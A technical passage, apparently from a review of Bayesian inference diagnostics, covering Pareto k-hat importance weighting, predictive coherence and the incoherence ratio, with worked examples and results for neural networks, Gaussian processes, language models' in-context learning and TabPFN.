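For a Gaussian posterior with two parameters, the theoretical $k$ of the best mean-field fit equals the size of the correlation that the fit ignores. In the straight-line example, $k$ is 0.77, so the fit fails the check. If we describe the line by its height at $x=2$ instead of its intercept, $k$ drops to 0.38 and the fit passes, which agrees with its much better variances. Yao and colleagues similarly reduced $\hat k$ from 1.00 to 0.64 in the eight schools model by rewriting the parameters.

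The diagnostic can also reveal unfinished training. In their linear regression, $\hat k$ was 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the software's default one. Although 0.61 counts as acceptable, SBC on the same model gave U-shaped histograms. The threshold allows errors as large as those for two parameters with a correlation of 0.7, where the mean-field variances are about half the correct ones and a nominal 95% interval covers 84%.

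### Where k-hat misleads

The importance weights compare the two distributions over all parameters jointly, so small errors accumulate. Suppose a network has 2,701 parameters, like the two-layer network discussed earlier, and that the posterior and $q$ are both Gaussian with independent parameters, but every standard deviation in $q$ is 10% too small. Each nominal 95% interval would still cover 92%, which most users would accept. But the logarithm of $w_s$ would have a standard deviation of about 7, so a sample one standard deviation above the average would count about 1,000 times as much as a typical one. With a few thousand samples, $\hat k$ would be far above 0.7.

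Experiments show the same deterioration in statistical models. Dhaka and colleagues found that $\hat k$ generally rose as they increased a regression from 2 to 50 coefficients. Yao and colleagues obtained a $\hat k$ of 9.8 for a cancer classifier with 7,129 input features. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) reports results for 50 simulated datasets with 5,000 candidate predictors. None of the fits that maximised the ordinary ELBO had a $\hat k$ of 0.7 or less, compared with 50% to 68% of the fits from methods that adapt the approximation to importance sampling. None of these studies tested Bayesian neural networks, but a network with thousands of weights will probably fail this check too, even if its predictions are good.

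A high $\hat k$ therefore shows that the joint approximation is poor or that importance sampling can't correct it, but a particular prediction may still be accurate. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024) fitted a model with 28 parameters to each of 157 supernovae. $\hat k$ did not appear to correlate with the difference between the variational and MCMC distance estimates, and they judged it ineffective for checking those estimates. Distance is only one of the 28 parameters, so we would expect this result if the errors were mostly in the others.

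A low $\hat k$ can also be misleading. An approximation that is much too wide gives no sample an enormous weight, so it can pass the $\hat k$ check easily. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, found a regression in which $\hat k$ was only 0.34 although the approximation had missed a strong correlation. Its covariance error was 0.72, and the posterior covariance itself measured 0.93 on the same scale. In the eight schools model, an approximation with a $\hat k$ of 0.40 was less accurate than one with 0.55, but more accurate after both were corrected with importance weights. They conclude that $\hat k$ indicates whether importance sampling will work, not whether the uncorrected approximation is accurate.

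They instead propose an upper bound on the error that can be computed from the ELBO and a related objective. The bound is rigorous but can be very loose. For the better of the two eight schools approximations, it was 15, while the errors in the mean, standard deviations and covariance were all below 1.

Importance weights can also fail to reveal missing peaks. Suppose the posterior has 80% of its probability near 0 and 20% near 3, and $q$ matches the first peak perfectly. Every sample from $q$ then has the same weight, so the weights don't reveal the second peak. For a network, missing peaks are harmless if they are rearrangements of the same hidden units, but not if they represent different functions. SBC has a better chance of finding such peaks because it draws the true setting from the whole prior.

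Importance weighting doesn't reliably correct a variational approximation when $\hat k$ is high. Dhaka and colleagues say that it almost always improves accuracy, and in some cases it greatly improved the estimated means and covariances. But on four of six datasets, it moved the predictive score of the standard variational fit further from HMC's. In one case, the score went from −2,512 to −5,418, while HMC scored −1,681.

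### Passing with the wrong model

None of these tests shows whether the model fits the real data; posterior predictive checks are used for that. Ordinary SBC does not use the real outputs, posterior SBC simulates its new data from the fitted model, and the importance weights compare $q$ only with the model's posterior.

For the straight line fitted to observations at −1 and 1, the mean-field approximation is exact, so the ranks would be uniform for every quantity, recalibration would change nothing, and all the importance weights would be equal. The line's prediction at 0 can still be badly wrong, as it was when the true curve was $3x^2$.

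## Checking whether predictions update as conditioning requires

Bayes' rule also determines how predictions should change when new data arrive, which provides a further test of inference without a reference posterior. Take a coin whose probability of heads has a uniform prior. After three heads in four tosses, the exact prediction for heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. Weighting these by today's forecast gives

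$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23,$$

which is today's prediction again. Now suppose an approximate method also gives 2/3 today but would move to 0.8 after a head and 0.6 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.733, so the method's own forecast implies that its prediction will rise by 0.067 on average, before anyone tosses the coin.

For a network, let $z$ be the next outputs at chosen inputs. The general condition is

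$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D},z)\,p(z\mid\mathcal{D})\,dz.$$

A procedure is coherent if its current posterior equals the average of its possible next posteriors, weighted by the probability it assigns to each next observation $z$. Statisticians also call this the martingale property, because a martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. Exact conditioning satisfies it because Bayes' rule gives $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D},z)\,p(z\mid\mathcal{D})=p(z\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$, and summing both sides over $z$ leaves the current posterior on the right. This holds for any prior and likelihood, so a violation points to the inference rather than the model.

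A trader who bets at incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a trader uses the approximate method's probabilities as prices. A bookmaker sells the trader, for about 33p, a bet that pays £1 if the toss after next is tails. The bookmaker also pays the trader about 27p for a promise to hand over the bet's price after the next toss, which will be 20p or 40p. After that toss, the bookmaker buys the bet back at the new price, and the trader returns the same sum to keep the promise. The trader loses about 7p whatever the coin does. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that if the trader must always be able to cover the largest possible payout, the greatest sure loss is a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of initial wealth, where $D$ is the total variation distance between today's prediction and the average future one. In this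 example, the fraction is 1/16.

### Sequential updates and forgetting

The mean-field fit to the straight line with inputs 1, 2 and 3 is incoherent. If we observe a fourth point at −2 and refit to all four, the variance of $f(-2)$ becomes 0.411, and its mean moves by 0.696 times the difference between the new output and its predicted mean. Under the current fit, that difference has variance 1.517. Averaged over possible outputs, the refitted prediction therefore has variance $0.411+0.696^2\times1.517=1.146$, more than double the current 0.517. With exact inference, both variances would be 2.292.

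The size of the violation does not reliably indicate the size of the error. If the next observation is at 2 instead, the average future variance of $f(2)$ is 0.488, only slightly below the current variance of 0.517, even though the current variance is 77% too large.

Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD on synthetic regression and image classification. They report that the methods updated inconsistently, forgot old data when they received new data in sequence, and violated predictive coherence. The paper's lay summary describes methods that behave as if they had seen new data when they had not.

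We can easily reproduce the first two failures with the straight line. Exact inference gives the same answer whether we fit four points together or fit three and then use the result as the prior for the fourth. If the fourth observation, at 6, is 1 higher than predicted, the prediction at 2 should rise by 0.14. A mean-field fit to all four points gets this right because its mean is exact. But if we keep only the mean-field posterior from the first three points and update that, the prediction at 2 rises by 0.29. The stored approximation has lost the correlation between intercept and slope, so one distant point can outweigh much of the information from the earlier observations.

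A drop in test accuracy isn't a reliable sign of forgetting, because new data can also correct an old belief. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore define forgetting as a loss of self-consistency in a model's predictions, and prove that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget. In a one-layer network trained on a sequence of classification tasks, their measure of forgetting rose sharply when the task changed.

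Pituk and colleagues' list includes SGLD, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Gaussian approximations, though a sampler can also fail because it hasn't run long enough. According to Reason and colleagues, the coherence check compared test metrics instead of whole predictive distributions, so it could miss some violations.

### The incoherence ratio

Reason and colleagues propose a measure that compares the distributions themselves. Let $P$ be today's prediction, $P^z$ the prediction after updating on $z$, and $Q$ the average of $P^z$ over the procedure's own forecast of $z$. The incoherence ratio is

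$$\Psi=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{MMD}^2(P^z,Q)\big]}.$$

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is a distance between distributions based on the averages of chosen features. For classification, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in class probabilities. The numerator of $\Psi$ measures systematic drift, and the denominator measures how much the updated prediction varies with the data. In the coin example they are 0.0089 and 0.0178, so $\Psi=0.5$. Drift accounts for $\Psi/(1+\Psi)$, or a third, of the average squared movement.

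To estimate the ratio, one simulates new outputs from the current prediction, updates the model on them, records the new prediction, and repeats the process from the original fit. This takes many updates but no test set or reference posterior. Real outputs would not work for this check, because predictions from a wrong model can drift systematically even under exact conditioning when the data don't follow the model's forecast.

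Randomness in the update itself, such as from a new random seed, increases the denominator and makes a method look more coherent. Updating twice on the same simulated data separates this noise from the response to the data. The ratio also depends on the features and the number of new observations, so its values are comparable only within one problem.

Reason and colleagues also provide a test of exact coherence, which works like a series of bets. It starts with wealth $E_0=1$ and bets in each round that the predictions will keep drifting in the direction seen so far:

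$$E_r=E_{r-1}(1+\lambda_r b_r).$$

Here $b_r$, between −1 and 1, measures how well the latest movement agrees with that direction. The stake $\lambda_r$ is between 0 and 1/2 and depends only on earlier rounds. If the procedure is coherent, every bet is fair, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. We can therefore reject coherence as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without fixing the number of rounds in advance.

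The test is slow to detect small violations. Sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise the data with a limited set of representative inputs, had a $\Psi$ more than two standard errors above zero on all 30 splits of three regression datasets. The test rejected coherence on only 4 of those splits within 500 rounds.

### Two equivalent rules that disagree

Incoherence matters most when a decision depends on how predictions will change, as in choosing which data to collect. One common rule picks the observation that most reduces the expected entropy of the prediction at a target input. For a candidate observation $a$, it has two standard forms:

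$$H[P]-\mathbb{E}_z H[P^{a,z}]\qquad\text{and}\qquad H[Q^a]-\mathbb{E}_z H[P^{a,z}].$$

The second is the mutual information between the new observation and the target. Under coherence $Q^a=P$, so the two are the same rule.

Reason and colleagues fitted a straight line to five points with inputs between 4 and 6, which gave the intercept and slope an exact posterior correlation of −0.97. The target input was 3.5, and the candidates were A, at input 2, and B, at input 16. These are the scores in nats:

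| Inference | Form of the rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Either | 0.081 | 0.068 |
| Mean-field | Entropy | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Mean-field | Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.014 |

With mean-field inference, the entropy form of the rule picks B and the mutual-information form picks A. Every quantity here has a closed formula, so the disagreement cannot come from optimisation error or sampling noise. A third form, based on the KL divergence between the updated and current predictions, stays close to the mutual information because its error is proportional to the square of a small incoherence.

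They then used a mean-field regression with 100 features to select 100 new points, one at a time, in each of 100 simulated tasks. The table shows how much worse the regression's test log loss was, averaged over the 100 steps, than when they used the exact posterior to select its points.

| Selection | Noise variance 0.8 | Noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field, entropy form | 0.270 | 1.966 |
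| Random | 0.156 | 0.929 |
| Mean-field, mutual information | 0.008 | 0.920 |

At the higher noise level, changing the form of the rule almost eliminated the loss without changing the model or its error bars. At the lower noise level, the mean-field variances were much less accurate, and selecting points by mutual information did no better than selecting them at random. Adjusting the predictions to agree with refits on all the candidate points reduced the excess to 0.009. That adjustment also changes the variances, so both the rule and the error bars can contribute to the loss.

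The failure on the *naval* data was different, because the selection rule there involved no forecast of an update.

### Results across model families

On eight tabular datasets, exact Gaussian processes and exact logistic regression had ratios within 0.0005 of zero, and the test never rejected either model. The logistic regression represented its posterior with 8,192 HMC draws and updated by reweighting them. Reweighting any fixed set of draws is coherent whether or not they represent the posterior, so the logistic regression result is a good control for the measure but doesn't check the HMC run.

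Among the approximate methods, BART, which samples sums of decision trees by Markov chain Monte Carlo, had a median ratio of 0.71. Much of this was sampling error. When Reason and colleagues reran the sampler on the original data with new seeds, the squared discrepancy was slightly larger than after an update. Each run kept 100 draws, equivalent to about two independent draws on two of the datasets and fewer than one on the third. Repeating the fit with no new data is therefore a useful check before attributing incoherence to an approximation.

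The next comparison used three-class classification tasks generated by random networks, each with 24 training points. Each model chose among ten batches of five new inputs. Each batch had only 243 possible labellings, so Reason and colleagues could compute the forms of the rule without sampling labellings. The table gives the median $\Psi$ over 1,000 tasks, how often the entropy and mutual-information forms chose different batches, and the average extra loss from following the entropy form when they did. The last column gives the KL divergence of the pre-update predictions from the true class probabilities; lower is better.

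| Model | $\Psi$ | Disagreements | Cost of a disagreement | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0% | – | 0.171 |
| IVON | 0.006 | 28% | 0.030 | 0.366 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 0.007 | 40% | 0.025 | 0.310 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.362 |
| Incremental transformer | 0.010 | 26% | 0.004 | 0.168 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 52% | 0.038 | 0.406 |
| Laplace, full covariance | 0.019 | 33% | 0.022 | 0.270 |
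| Laplace, diagonal | 0.047 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.269 |
| MC dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.478 |

IVON and Bayes by backprop are mean-field variational methods. The transformer learned to predict directly from data by training on many simulated tasks. The exact row is an average over 8,192 candidate networks.

The ratio correlated well with how far incoherence distorted the selection scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 within a task. Whether a distortion changes the choice also depends on how close the scores of the best two batches are. Bayes by backprop and the transformer had almost the same $\Psi$, but the selection rules disagreed on 80% of decisions for Bayes by backprop and 26% for the transformer.

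Accuracy predicted the loss from a disagreement better than $\Psi$ did. Across the eight approximate models, the average loss had a rank correlation of 0.90 with distance from the truth and 0.24 with $\Psi$. For individual disagreements, these correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.01, so accuracy predicts a model's average loss much better than the loss from a single decision. The entropy form even made the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements, depending on the model.

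The $\Psi$ column does not rank the methods by closeness to the posterior. The two mean-field methods look more coherent than the full-covariance Laplace approximation, but their predictions were less accurate. Both also used a tenth of the usual penalty for distance from the prior and updated from their previous posterior instead of refitting, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the independence assumption.

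A separate experiment with sparse Gaussian processes did have a known exact posterior. One version kept its 14 representative inputs fixed during the update, and another chose them again. The two versions made identical predictions before the update. Choosing the inputs again made the update less coherent, raising $\Psi$ from 0.066 to 0.45, but brought the updated predictions closer to the exact ones, with a KL divergence of 0.12 instead of 0.17.

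### Language models and tabular models

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. Several researchers have proposed that this in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea by giving models a series of random outcomes and letting them generate more. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian model's forecast for the next outcome must equal its average forecast for any later one. If the two differ, the model has changed its prediction in response to its own output.

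The tests covered Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all now several generations old. Given 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 tosses. Given numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even when the generated sequences were half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple verbal task about symptoms and disease.

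Small errors build up over long paths. If each step has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour, the chance of at least one departure is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but on coin tosses the models' behaviour over short paths was often close to Bayesian.

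Later work supports this more qualified reading. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trace the effect of example order to how transformers encode position. They still find that predictions are closer to Bayesian ones than to maximum-likelihood ones, especially with few examples. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) assumes Bayesian behaviour but takes steps to protect that assumption, shuffling the examples and filtering out generated data that violate it.

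Tabular foundation models should be more coherent, because their developers train them on simulated datasets to imitate Bayesian predictions. *TabPFN*, the best known, also ignores the order of the rows. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that the predictions of such networks become slightly narrower over the first few self-generated observations and then stabilise. In *TabMGP* (2025), Ng, Fong and colleagues started TabPFN with 100 observations and let it generate about 1,000 more. The total discrepancy between successive predictions kept growing, which suggests that TabPFN violates both coherence and a weaker condition that allows small departures if their total is finite. Ng and colleagues caution that in the later steps the discrepancies were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

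Ng and colleagues nevertheless derived useful uncertainty estimates from these generated datasets. In one test with real inputs and simulated outputs, their nominal 95% regions covered the target 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a Bayesian baseline. However, the baseline is a weak comparison because its prior was an approximate posterior from the same data. It therefore used the data twice, and its total variance was about half that of the approximation it started from.

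Reason and colleagues found that TabPFN had the lowest log loss on seven of their eight datasets, but on the classification datasets its $\Psi$ was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation. Part of the cause is preprocessing outside the network, which the software refits by default whenever data arrive. On one credit dataset, $\Psi$ was 0.43 with the default preprocessing and 0.07 with most of it switched off. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) finds a related inconsistency across the columns of a table. This is another reason to test coherence before relying on it, though it doesn't refute the martingale property itself.

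### How a coherent procedure can still be wrong

A procedure that never changes its prediction satisfies the coherence equation trivially, just as returning the prior can pass simulation-based calibration. A procedure that learns can also pass without representing epistemic uncertainty. For example, predicting the observed frequency of heads gives 3/4 after three heads in four tosses. The next prediction is 4/5 if the next toss is heads and 3/5 if it is tails, which average to 3/4 when weighted by the predicted probabilities of those outcomes. Yet the same rule predicts heads with certainty after a single head. Its lack of epistemic uncertainty helps to explain why ordinary logistic regression with a single weight setting had a median $\Psi$ of only 0.007.

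A procedure can also be coherent because it conditions correctly in a different model. Suppose we start from the uniform prior and count every toss twice, which is the same as tempering the likelihood at $T=1/2$. After three heads in four tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 0.70 instead of 0.67. It will rise to 0.75 if the next toss is heads and fall to 0.58 if it is tails, and the average of these, weighted by the predicted probabilities of heads and tails, is 0.70. No coherence test of these next-toss predictions could reveal the mistake, because exact inference with a prior that favours biased coins always gives the same predictions.

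An approximation can satisfy the equation for one update and fail it for another. With observations at −1 and 1, the mean-field fit to the straight line is exact. If the next two observations are at −2 and 2, the intercept and slope remain independent, and the equation holds. If the next observation is only at 2, they become correlated, which a mean-field fit can't represent. Averaging the future predictions then gives $f(2)$ a variance of 1.86 instead of today's 1.67. Since today's prediction is exact, the error comes from the update. Exact inference would satisfy the equation for every set of new inputs, even if a straight line were the wrong model.
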